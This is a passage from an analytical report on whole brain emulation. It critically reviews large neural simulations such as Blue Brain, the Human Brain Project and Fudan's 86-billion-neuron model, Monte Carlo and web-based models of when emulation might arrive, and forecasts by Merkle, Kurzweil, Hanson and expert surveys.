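Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed about twenty neural simulations. The largest that used detailed electrical equations, from 2006, had 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses. An IBM Blue Gene supercomputer took 5,942 seconds to compute one second of its activity.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing load of this run at half a million FLOPS per neuron by dividing the computer's nominal speed, 11.5 teraflops, by the number of neurons. This ignores how slowly the simulation ran. Running it in real time would have required almost 6,000 times as much, or about 3 billion FLOPS per neuron. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPS, three hundred times the roadmap's level 4 requirement, even though the simulation used only six compartments per neuron, far fewer than the ten thousand assumed for level 5. Real programs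 can evidently need much more computing power than one would estimate by counting the model's operations.

In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, the roadmap's figures for a whole human brain, on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. Storing that many connections would have taken thousands of terabytes, so the program regenerated each random connection whenever it was needed.

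This method works only if a rule can generate the connections. No short rule can reproduce the wiring of a particular brain, so an emulation has to store every connection. Sandberg and Bostrom call Izhikevich's model "rather ill suited for brain emulation".

Most of the other programs did store their connections, although they too drew the properties of individual neurons from random distributions instead of scans. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expected a random network to need as much memory as an emulation of the same size and detail. A large run can thus test whether a computer could run an emulation, but not whether anyone knows enough about a brain to emulate it.

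The survey gave no forecast of its own. The networks seemed to be growing quickly, but there were too few to estimate a trend, and modellers had chosen network sizes to suit their computers. Some claims were also hard to check. The survey noted that nobody had documented the claimed performance of CCortex, a 2003 network that supposedly had 20 billion neurons.

### Blue Brain and the ten-year claim

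The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland, in 2005. It first aimed to model one neocortical column of a rat, a small cylinder of cortex with about 10,000 neurons. The simulated neurons were far more detailed than Izhikevich's. *The Blue Brain Project*, a 2007 conference poster, describes how the team built them from data on gene activity, ion channels, cell shape and electrical recordings.

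Markram became much bolder about dates between 2006 and 2009. Boston University's *Mind over matter*, a report on a talk he gave there in May 2006, quotes him as saying that the project would probably "outlive all of us". In *A brain in a supercomputer*, a talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, Markram (2009) said that building a brain was not impossible and that "We can do it within 10 years". He added that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to address the conference.

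The project's own figures gave little support for 2019. According to the roadmap's survey, Blue Brain used a computer with a peak speed of 22.4 teraflops to simulate 10,000 neurons. At the same ratio, 86 billion neurons would need 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPS, almost 90 times the speed of the fastest machine on the TOP500 list in 2026. Markram told the audience that simulating the neocortex required only a handful of equations and a very big computer. He did not mention how long it might take to measure the values in those equations, a step that has held up even the worm models.

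Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes the ten-year promise as a sound bite that spread around the world. The magazine had also published a much vaguer forecast. According to a summary printed with an article by Markram (2012), by 2020 digital brains might represent the inner workings of a single brain cell "or even the whole brain".

In 2015 Blue Brain released a simulation of 30,000 rat neurons. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), a magazine article published exactly ten years after Markram's talk, gives this as 0.15% of the rat's brain. The true share must be smaller, since 30,000 neurons would be only 0.04% of a mouse's brain, which has fewer neurons than a rat's.

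A later model, published in 2024, covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The project's models grew from 10,000 neurons in 2007 to 4.2 million in 2024, a tenfold increase about every six and a half years. At that pace, a model would reach 86 billion neurons around 2052. This is a crude extrapolation from a single project, but it shows how much more slowly the team worked than it had promised.

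According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team built the 2024 model by placing cell bodies of 60 types at the densities found in experiments and giving them copies of branches that researchers had traced from real neurons. The program put a synapse wherever an axon came close enough to another neuron's branches, then deleted synapses until their density matched measurements. Nobody had traced the wiring of the tissue that the model represents, although the team calls the result a reconstruction. If connections between real neurons depend on anything more than closeness, the model will not reproduce that pattern. The neuroscientist Frégnac has criticised the approach for aiming at a brain that is realistically connected only in a statistical sense.

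The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of living animals, and shutting down selected simulated neurons gave results like those of experiments that silence neurons with light. Other tests were less convincing. The team compared the model with responses to whisker movements, although it represents a part of the cortex outside the main whisker area. The team also had to approximate sensory input and other long-range connections. As with the fitted worm models, even a good match would not show that the mechanisms were right.

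### IBM's cat-sized cortex

Four months after Markram's talk, IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had about 10⁹ neurons and 10¹³ synapses, according to the title of the paper cited in Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*. An IBM group that included one of the same researchers had simulated 8 million simple neurons in 2007, so the neuron count grew more than a hundredfold in two years.

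Markram objected publicly that the network was not a cat's brain, since its neurons were simple points without the branches and ion channels of real ones. He was right about the biology. Having as many neurons as a cat does not show that the network could do anything a cat does, though people could easily assume so from the word "cat". His own team's neurons were more detailed, but a program had inferred their connections, so neither project had a copy of any animal's circuits.

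The two projects also had different purposes. IBM's work was part of SyNAPSE, a US defence research programme to develop computer chips inspired by the brain. Modha (2009), who led the IBM team, presented the simulation in *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter* as evidence that a "cognitive computing chip" was feasible. A chip designer can borrow useful features of the brain and leave out the rest, which a brain emulator can't do.

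The run was a considerable achievement in high-performance computing, the field the Gordon Bell Prize recognizes. It used every node and all the memory of Dawn, a new supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and a manager there told Berkeley Lab that this had helped to test the machine. By the roadmap's memory figures, 10¹³ synapses would fill 80 terabytes, a hundredth of the memory needed for a human brain.

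### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission selected the Human Brain Project, which Markram had founded, as a ten-year research initiative with a budget of about a billion euros. The Commission paid only part of that budget, according to Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures*. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* gives the project's goal as simulating the entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023.

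The Human Brain Project soon met opposition. In July 2014, nearly 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission, calling the project poorly conceived and carried out, and unsuited to be the centrepiece of European neuroscience. By 2015 the project was in disarray, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. A mediation committee sided with the critics that year and asked the project to focus on fewer priorities and change its unusual governance system.

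The project then turned mainly to research software. It collected existing data about the brain, built tools for searching them, and developed simulators that other scientists could use to run their own models. These became a shared platform called EBRAINS. Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director, maintained in 2019 that such an infrastructure had been part of the plan from the start. That may well be true, but the infrastructure was not the goal that had attracted public attention.

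The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without having built a human brain in a computer. In 2019, the scientists interviewed for *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* had struggled to name a major contribution it had made. A handful of interviews, several of them with sceptics, is a weak basis for judging a programme of this size. The article allows that the project may have made contributions and says only that they attracted little attention for the money spent.

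The project missed its date, but it worked on other things for most of its duration, so its failure does not show what a billion euros spent on simulation alone would have achieved. Markram blamed what he called political resistance for slowing him down. The critics thought that too little was known about how the brain works to simulate it in ten years on any budget. Blue Brain's progress supports the critics' view, because that project kept its original aim and had still modelled only a small piece of rat cortex.

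### What the simulations were for

Markram's founding paper, *The Blue Brain Project* (2006), describes biologically accurate models as an aid to understanding how the brain works and how it goes wrong. He gave similar reasons in the 2009 talk, saying that a working model would bring scattered data together, reduce the need for animal experiments and help find better drugs for mental disorders. He later said he had never meant the simulation to pass for a person or be an artificial intelligence, although that is hard to reconcile with the hologram.

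Several Human Brain Project scientists compared brain simulation to weather forecasting. Meteorologists understand the physics of small volumes of air, and a large simulation computes how those volumes behave together. A brain simulation could likewise connect the behaviour of neurons, which biologists can measure, to the behaviour of whole animals. The physicist-turned-neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall replied that the weather is not about anything but itself, whereas a brain takes in information about the world and moves a body. A simulation without eyes or limbs would leave out what the tissue is for. This is a good argument for adding a body, as the worm and fly modellers have done, but not an argument against large simulations themselves.

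Grace Lindsay, another neuroscientist, raised a more serious problem. She argued that a simulated brain would be valuable for testing ideas, but that scientists would need very advanced ideas about the brain before they could build one. Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption that an emulation needs no theory of the whole brain partly answers her. Blue Brain could not test that assumption because it had no wiring map, so its modellers had to decide for themselves which rules of connection mattered.

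Some critics preferred smaller models built to answer a particular question. Chris Eliasmith's Spaun has 2.5 million simplified neurons, fewer than the 2024 rat model, yet it can do simple arithmetic and solve basic reasoning problems because its designers arranged the neurons for those tasks. Spaun is therefore no closer to an emulation, but it shows that a network's size is a poor guide to what it can do.

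### Eighty-six billion neurons at Fudan University

The first human-scale simulations that stored their connections and ran at practical speeds came more than a decade after Izhikevich's. In 2021 a Japanese team reported a model of the human cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. It ran on 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer and reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene.

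A team at Fudan University in Shanghai then simulated the whole brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a network of up to 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, with four types of synapse. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). Schons reports that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed, so the run would have taken about ten hours.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Times slower than life | Source of the connections |
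| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 10,000 | 4.2 million | Random, regenerated when needed |
| Japanese cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | About 80 | 578 | Distance rules based on anatomy |
| Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | About 560 | 65 to 119 | Probabilities based on brain scans |

The Fudan network has the right number of neurons but far too few synapses. Schons rounds its average to 600 per neuron and puts the real number at five to ten times that. Limited memory is a likely reason. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes, so together they had 224 terabytes, or less than five bytes per synapse, compared with the roadmap's eight.

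The Fudan network had one twenty-first of the connections required for the roadmap's level 4 and ran 65 to 119 times too slowly. If the load grows in proportion to the synapses, the cluster fell short of a level 4 computer by a factor of about 1,400 to 2,500, or 230 to 420 with the newer estimate of 170 trillion synapses. By Linpack speed alone, a level 4 computer has existed since 2022, but running a brain-sized network is evidently a much harder test.

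More computing power would not supply the missing data on how individual neurons are connected. The researchers used an MRI scan, reportedly of one team member's brain, divided into 3 mm cubes that each contain nearly two million neurons on average. One type of scan indicated how many neurons to put in each cube, another how likely the cubes were to be connected, and a third what share of connections stayed local. The program could then assign individual connections at random.

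Some of the proportions also look wrong. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, neurons in the cortex and the regions beneath it received 1,000 synapses on average, and those in the brainstem and cerebellum received 100. For the synapses to total 47.8 trillion, about half of the neurons would have to be in the first group, but in a real human brain about four fifths are in the cerebellum.

The team tuned the network until its activity reproduced the signals recorded by functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen. These changes follow the activity of large groups of neurons with a delay. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports an average correlation of 0.93 between the simulated and measured signals of a resting brain. Because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit those same signals, the correlation is mostly evidence that the fitting worked.

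A visual task was a somewhat better test. The researchers estimated the input to the visual cortex from a scan and injected it into the network. The correlation was above 0.98 in the input regions and 0.75 across the whole cortex. After further training, the model's predictions of how people rated emotional images correlated at 0.655 with the real ratings.

Even a perfect match to the scanner data would leave the wiring almost entirely undetermined, because an enormous number of different networks could produce the same averages over two million neurons. By the roadmap's definition this is a simulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues class the human-scale runs as computing feasibility studies. The scan provided the rough layout of a person's brain but no measurements of individual synapses, so the network cannot contain that person's memories.

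## Probability models of the arrival date

Whole brain emulation requires advances in scanning and neuroscience as well as computing, so a table of earliest years for computing can't date it alone. A probability model gives each requirement a range of possible dates and calculates when the last of them is likely to be met. The result is later than one would expect from the separate dates. If three independent requirements each have an 80% chance of being met by some year, the chance that all three are met by then is 51%. With six, it is 26%.

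### The Uncertain Future

An early model, the web application *The Uncertain Future*, had users enter a probability distribution for each separate question and then calculated what their answers implied. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built it mostly in the summer of 2008. The institute's page for the application credits Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Thomas McCabe, Michael Anissimov, Rolf Nelson, Bryan Bishop and Michael Blume. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) gave the reasons for this approach, which were that the best-known futurists each described a single course of events and that people tend to put too much confidence in a future they can easily picture.

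The Uncertain Future, a website about when human-level AI would arrive, treated copying the brain as one of two routes to it. The site called this route "neuromorphic AI", a term that usually means AI that borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying it. The site's *Frequently Asked Questions* define neuromorphic AI as a software model of the human brain that is detailed enough to reproduce general intelligence, even if its programmers don't understand how it works. This is close to emulation, though the model need not match any particular person.

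Five questions covered this route:

- How likely is it that human-level AI is possible at all?
- When will Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, end?
- How much computing power does a model of the brain need?
- How much money will the best-funded project have for computers?
- When will neuroscientists know enough to build the model?

Users could draw their own curves or load presets based on published claims. For the last question, Henry Markram's preset centred on 2018, Ray Kurzweil's on 2029, and one based on a sceptical neurobiologist on 2266.

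*A5 Math* describes how the software multiplied three probabilities for each year from 2010 to 2070: that AI is possible, that the best-funded project can afford the hardware by then, and that the knowledge exists by then. The project can afford the hardware if the computing power that a dollar buys exceeds the power needed divided by the money available. Both quantities had lognormal distributions, so their logarithms follow bell curves. The logarithm of their ratio then follows a bell curve too, which let the software compute the probability directly.

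Suppose a user sets the requirement at 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, give or take a factor of a thousand, which was the preset for Bostrom's estimate. The user also expects a budget of $30 million, give or take a factor of three. *How much money will be available*, a help page, suggests this sum for a project with a wealthy private backer. A dollar must then buy about 7 × 10¹¹ operations per second, still give or take a factor of a thousand, because the requirement is much more uncertain than the budget. On the roadmap's commodity trend, a dollar buys about 10¹⁰ operations per second in 2030, which has a 27% chance of being enough. If the user thinks AI is 90% likely to be possible and gives even odds that the knowledge exists by 2030, the resulting probability for 2030 is 0.9 × 0.27 × 0.5, or 12%.

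Multiplying in this way treats the user's doubts as independent, but The Uncertain Future acknowledges that they are not. Both the computing and the neuroscience become easier if a coarse model of the brain is enough, and harder if fine detail matters. In the example, the answer would double to 24% if the knowledge always existed whenever the hardware did. Ignoring such links understates the chance of both very early arrival and very long delay.

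For the second route, AI designed without copying the brain, the user entered dates directly. According to *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, the software also treated the two routes as independent. If brain copying has a 12% chance by 2030 and designed AI has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.88 × 0.80, or about 30%. Later questions allowed for catastrophes that would stop research and for human intelligence enhancement that would speed it up.

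The site's output depended on the user, so there was no single forecast to check. It was more useful for locating disagreements, because two people with very different dates could use it to find out whether they differed about chips, budgets or neuroscience.

### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

In 2014 Sandberg built a model of emulation alone, with his own numbers in it. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results spread. Each run of his model made six draws:

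1. **Level of detail.** The average lies on the detailed side of level 5, following the opinion at the 2007 workshop, with a spread of about one level. The level fixes the processing power needed.
2. **Budget for the computer.** This lies between $1 million and $1 billion, with equal chances for each tenfold range, so $1–10 million is as likely as $100 million to $1 billion.
3. **Future computing prices.** The program took a random resample of historical data and fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off.
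4. **Start of serious scanning.** At some point within 30 years, researchers move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains.
5. **Time to succeed at scanning.** The draw comes from a bell curve with an average of ten years and a standard deviation of ten, by analogy with the effort to sequence the human genome. The program flips the sign of any negative result.
6. **Time to turn a scan into a working model.** This clock starts together with scanning, but the standard deviation is 30 years.

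Emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Sandberg found neuroscience the hardest to estimate. A forecaster would like to compare it with similar past projects, but nobody will know which ones are similar until the work is well advanced.

The following draw is an illustration worked by hand, not one of Sandberg's own runs. Level 5 emulation needs 10²² FLOPS, so on a budget of $30 million each dollar has to buy 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS. For simplicity, computing follows the roadmap's commodity trend without levelling off, and reaches that figure in 2058. Serious scanning starts in 2026 and takes 14 years, to 2040. Neuroscience starts the same year and takes 25 years, to 2051. Emulation therefore arrives in 2058, when the last requirement, hardware, is ready. If neuroscience had taken 45 years instead, emulation would have arrived in 2071, 13 years after the hardware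 was ready.

### What 100,000 runs gave

Sandberg's main version used computing data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Appendices give results with William Nordhaus's older dataset, which the first versions of the paper used, and with pure exponential growth instead of S-curves.

| | Main version | Older computing data | Exponential growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of arrivals by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
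| Half of arrivals by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Three quarters of arrivals by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Arrivals before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | Close to none |
| Runs that never reach emulation | 20% | 51% | None in principle |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | Nearly always |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | Rarely |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Rarely |

The dates are based only on the runs in which emulation arrives. With the main data, half of these successful runs, or 40% of all runs, reach emulation by 2064. It takes until around 2070 for half of all runs to reach it. With the older data, more than half of all runs never reach emulation, so there is no equivalent date. The model assumes that emulation is possible and that somebody eventually solves the neuroscience, so every failure in the table comes from computing power levelling off too soon.

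Accounts of the estimate often omit this condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives the probability of emulation by 2064 as about 50% without mentioning the condition. It also attributes the figure to the 2008 roadmap, which gave no probabilities.

The older data produce earlier dates on average because the average excludes failed runs, which are far more common with the older data. In the median run with those data, a dollar buys about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2100. At that price a level 5 computer costs about $16 million, but a level 6 one costs $16 billion, far above the largest budget. Demanding runs that would have arrived late therefore fail instead. The share for hardware is also misleading because it leaves out the failures. When they are included, hardware is the obstacle in about two thirds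 of all runs with either dataset.

Robin Hanson, who had attended the 2007 workshop, wrote *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post objecting to the levelling off in the version with the older data. He accepted that progress might slow, but found it very hard to believe that computing costs would permanently stop falling by about 2040, while artificial hardware was still much more expensive than biological brains, which seem far from optimal. He added that a fixed ceiling on budgets amounts to assuming that economic growth ends too.

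Hanson's objection seems right, and it especially undermines the 51%. The exponential version removes the ceiling on computing, yet its median is half a century later because a single exponential fitted to the whole record follows the slow long-term trend and misses the speed-up after 2000. For a level 5 emulation on a $30 million budget, arrival in 2115 implies that computing per dollar improves tenfold only about every 14 years from 2014. The actual pace since 2008 has been tenfold every five to six years, so this version is a poor test of what happens when costs keep falling.

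Sandberg wanted readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses". Running it 100,000 times reduces sampling noise but adds no knowledge about neuroscience. The model is still useful because it shows how each guess affects the result.

### Why the last ingredient matters

If neuroscience comes last, computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime. When the missing knowledge arrives, there is a hardware overhang, a surplus of computing power that could immediately run many emulations or a few very fast ones. Sandberg measured this overhang as the number of emulations $1 million could run when the first one becomes possible. If hardware comes last, that number is between 0.001 and 1, because the first emulation costs between $1 million and $1 billion.

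In the hand-worked draw with neuroscience delayed to 2071, $1 million would pay for between two and three emulations, or about 27,000 if level 4 had been enough. The biggest surpluses therefore occur only when the breakthrough comes late and the brain is simpler to model than expected. Among Sandberg's runs in which scanning or neuroscience came last, most had a surplus below a thousand, but a quarter reached several billion and a tenth reached 10¹⁶.

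Those last figures are not credible. In the top 5% of the computing curves, a dollar buys at least 3 × 10⁵² operations per second by 2100. Sandberg cites a limit of 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of computer that uses single atoms as bits, so a dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of computer. Such curves barely affect the arrival dates, because hardware is ready early in those runs anyway, but they greatly inflate the overhang.

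A late scanning breakthrough would also leave a surplus, but there might be only a few scanned brains to copy. Either breakthrough could follow a long period without apparent progress in the field. The effect on society would depend on who controls the computers and the scans.

Electricity might limit the surplus, but Sandberg left the cost of energy out of the model. In most of his runs an emulation used far more power than a living brain, and in some it used more than the world generated in 2010.

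### Ingredients the models left out

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, asked whether emulation could arrive by 2063. They listed four necessary technologies: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and environment. They thought the two most uncertain factors were whether tiny probes could collect data inside a living brain and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They used these factors to define four scenarios, and judged the most likely to be the one in which emulation arrives and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

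Eth and colleagues compared four scenarios without giving a distribution of dates, and the most likely of four scenarios can still have a probability well below one half. Just under 40% of all Sandberg's runs had succeeded by 2063, so the two forecasts are fairly close. They disagree more about the main obstacle, which is most often computing power in Sandberg's model and the measurement of living neurons for Eth and colleagues. The latter view has held up better, as *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between the large wiring maps that researchers can now make and the limited activity they can record from the same neurons.

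*Will We Hit a Wall* (Alstott 2014) criticizes most forecasts for covering only a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on. Slow progress in an omitted technology could delay emulation, and that technology may not be an obvious one. The final date in Sandberg's model is the latest of three arrival dates, so adding a fourth could only leave it unchanged or make it later.

### The assumptions in 2026

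Several of Sandberg's assumptions now look wrong, and they don't all err in the same direction.

His computing curves were too steep. In the median run, a dollar buys 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations per second by 2100. Reaching that from the commodity trend's 2014 value requires a tenfold gain every 4.4 years on average, and faster gains early on because the curves flatten later.

The computing requirement may be lower than he assumed. With the newer model of five compartments per neuron, about $600 million of Nvidia's B200 chips could store a human brain's synapses and, with event-driven updating, perform roughly enough arithmetic. That is within his budget range, so the richest projects can more or less buy the hardware for this level of detail already, provided the emulation omits the long-term synaptic changes that underlie learning. Storing the variables for those changes would raise the price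 to slightly above $1 billion. If an emulation needs thousands of compartments per neuron, sufficiently powerful computers are still decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the roadmap's estimates for different levels of detail span 15 orders of magnitude.

Sandberg also left memory out because he thought storage would very likely be sufficient many years before processing was. The chip counts for event-driven models show that memory is now the tighter limit.

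His guesses about scanning look optimistic. He defines serious work as starting when researchers move to an industrial effort at the scale of whole brains, but the largest funded projects in 2026 still aim at 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. If every year from 2014 to 2044 was equally likely at first, the average start date was 2029. Since that work hasn't started yet, the average is now 2035, which delays both scanning and neuroscience by about six years. The ten-year average for success also looks short, since the Wellcome Trust thought a mouse connectome alone could take 17 years. The program makes negative draws positive, so about one run in seven finishes scanning within three years of starting.

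The model sets no budget for scanning, although Sandberg suggested adding one. MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary by the company that coordinated the *State of Brain Emulation* report, shows the cost of mapping a neuron falling towards $1 by 2030. Even at that price, a human connectome would cost $86 billion, 86 times the model's maximum budget for computers. The model's estimate that scanning comes last in 8% of cases is therefore probably too low.

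Neuroscience probably also deserves more than 35%, since a lack of data, rather than of computing power, has held back the worm, fly and fish models. The last obstacle to a human emulation could still be a different one. Sandberg's model also treats the neuroscience as equally hard at every level of detail. In its runs, a finer level raises only the computing requirement, although it would also mean imaging more molecules and measuring more properties. The Uncertain Future acknowledged the same fault in its own model.

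Together, these changes make a hardware overhang both more likely and smaller than Sandberg's figures imply. The world's AI chips could hold about 440 human brains in the five-compartment model if they did nothing else.

Neither model covered the case where advanced AI arrives first and takes over the research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, estimates how long the remaining steps would take even with superintelligent help. Learning how neurons compute and change would take 3 to 12 months, because cultured neurons need time to mature. Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4. These steps mostly have to follow one another, so the memo adds their durations to get a total of 7 to 20 months, whereas Sandberg took the latest of three dates. The total is close to a minimum, because by the memo's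 figures a scan in three months would need about 64,000 fast microscopes, which would have to be built first.

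## Forecasts by individuals and surveys of experts

Most published dates for brain emulation are personal judgements without a model that readers could rerun. They also refer to different events: the first affordable computer that could run an emulation, the first generic human emulation, or the first copy of a particular person. Some of the best-known dates are for other milestones, such as a complete wiring map of the brain or human-level AI.

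### Merkle's wiring map

In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, Merkle (1989) wrote that a complete analysis of the human brain's connections was "only a few decades away". He calculated, more optimistically, that the cost would fall below $1 billion within 10 to 20 years, or between 1999 and 2009.

He calculated that a human brain contains 1.3 × 10²¹ voxels at a resolution of 10 nm, close to the roadmap's figure 19 years later. He proposed cutting the brain into 70,000 slices, each a micrometre thick and as wide as the brain. Each slice would be a hundred voxels deep, so the microscopes would image it from about 300 angles and software would reconstruct the interior, as a CT scanner does with X-rays. A thousand electron microscopes at $500,000 each would finish the imaging in three years and use up half the budget.

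Merkle based his date on the cost of computing. He allowed 10,000 operations per voxel for reconstructing the images and tracing the neurons, which would have cost $340 billion with the chips then available. He expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper every decade, which would reduce that cost to $3.4 billion after ten years and $34 million after twenty. The whole project would fit within $1 billion sometime during the second decade.

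That price trend was only slightly too steep, so the computing probably became affordable roughly on schedule. But microscopes are still too slow for Merkle's plan, which required each one to record about 14 billion voxels a second, 70 to 140 times what the fastest machines sustain today. He had checked that existing electron beams were strong enough, but his plan also needed equipment that nobody had built, such as a stage that carries slices past the beam without stopping.

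The other gap was software for tracing neurons. Merkle argued that computers would eventually trace them because people already could, but he admitted that he couldn't tell from this whether it would take a few years or a few centuries. Proofreading still makes up most of the estimated cost of mapping even a mouse brain.

Even a finished map would not have been an emulation. Merkle planned to store a "stick figure" of each neuron, with about 100 bits per synapse. He said little about the cells' electrical behavior, remarking that covering it properly would have doubled the length of the paper.

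### Kurzweil's hardware curve

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to reproduce the functions of the brain's regions. Uploading a particular person might take 10¹⁹, because the model would have to follow the complicated interactions inside each neuron's branches. He expected successful uploading by the end of the 2030s and called this estimate conservative.

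Kurzweil's best-known forecasts are about AI and do not require anyone to scan a brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and a technological singularity, a drastic break in human history, around 2045. AI Impacts reconstructs his argument for 2045 as an extrapolation of computing prices and spending, combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to transform society.

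Kurzweil's price forecast now looks far too optimistic. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s, so a computer for an uploaded person would cost about $100,000. At the chip prices given earlier, $1,000 buys 1.1 to 3.6 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so computing would have to become roughly 28,000 to 90,000 times cheaper within a few years. Lower-precision arithmetic narrows that gap but doesn't close it.

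Kurzweil also disagreed with the roadmap about how much understanding an emulation needs, and doubted that anyone could copy the brain piece by piece without it. In some neurons the concentration of a transmitter matters, and in others its position relative to an ion channel, so scientists must know which matters before they can decide what to scan for. His uploading date therefore depends on progress in neuroscience as well as in chips. He thought that brain modelling was also improving exponentially, which is hard to reconcile with the slow progress in four decades of work on the worm C. elegans.

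### Hanson's century

Hanson explored the economics of uploading in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), long before he attended the Oxford workshop. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that computers and brain scans would be fast and cheap enough for emulation "in a few decades" if trends continued, while models of every relevant type of neuron part might well take longer. He gave no year for emulation itself, but guessed that copying the brain was the best chance of achieving advanced machine intelligence within a century.

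Hanson expected researchers to develop the cell models because they had already produced adequate ones for some neuron parts with only modest effort, and he saw no reason why the rest should be harder. But researchers tend to start with whatever is easiest to measure, as the gaps in OpenWorm's data suggest, which is a reason to expect the remaining parts to be harder.

In the 2008 article, Hanson also derived a date from the history of growth. He divided history into eras of steady growth and counted how many times the growing quantity doubled in each. He got nine doublings for the hunting economy, seven for farming, ten so far for industry, and sixteen for the much earlier growth of animal brains. If the industrial era also lasts sixteen doublings, the next jump in growth should come by around 2075, and he thought the most likely cause was a machine substitute for human labour. At his figure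 of 15 years per doubling, however, six more doublings would take until nearly 2100. The eras are also too few, and their doubling counts too varied, to support a precise date.

Hanson's estimate hardly changed afterwards. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a Scientific American interview about his 2016 book on emulation, he said that computers, scans and cell models would probably all be good enough within roughly a century. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on the same book, he added that the timing depends on the level of detail at which the brain must be modelled, a question the roadmap also raised.

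*Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011), a blog post about a podcast with Hanson, called it implausible that people would port brains to computers in the next few decades, and saw no reason to think a functionally equivalent copy would ever be possible. This objection applies to emulation at any date, and whether it succeeds depends largely on scale separation. In print, Hanson had given "a few decades" only for the computers and the scans.

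### Polls about AI

Several polls of the period asked about human-level AI, with the brain as one possible route to it. The poll that came closest to asking about brain models was taken at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference on fifty years of AI research, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) prints some of its results. The organisers asked when, at the earliest, people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 respondents, 49% chose an option within 50 years, 29% chose a hundred years or more, and 21% chose never. An emulation is supposed to work without that understanding, so someone could consistently answer "never" and still expect one.

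In January 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute polled the participants of its conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. The form defined this as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, so the 2050 estimate is not specific to whole brain emulation.

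Respondents also predicted how similar the first such machine would be to the human brain. Eight of the 32 chose "extremely close to biology", described on the form as whole brain emulation or uploading. Twelve expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and twelve expected a completely artificial one. With so few answers, the result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

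The 2011 form also included a question about which milestone would make respondents expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Eight of the 24 listed answers mentioned emulation, mostly of a mammal such as a dog or a monkey. The roadmap's computing trends imply a gap of about five years between emulating a monkey and emulating a human, but a longer gap between a mouse and a human.

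Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) responded. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to it, and respondents could tick any number of 17 options.

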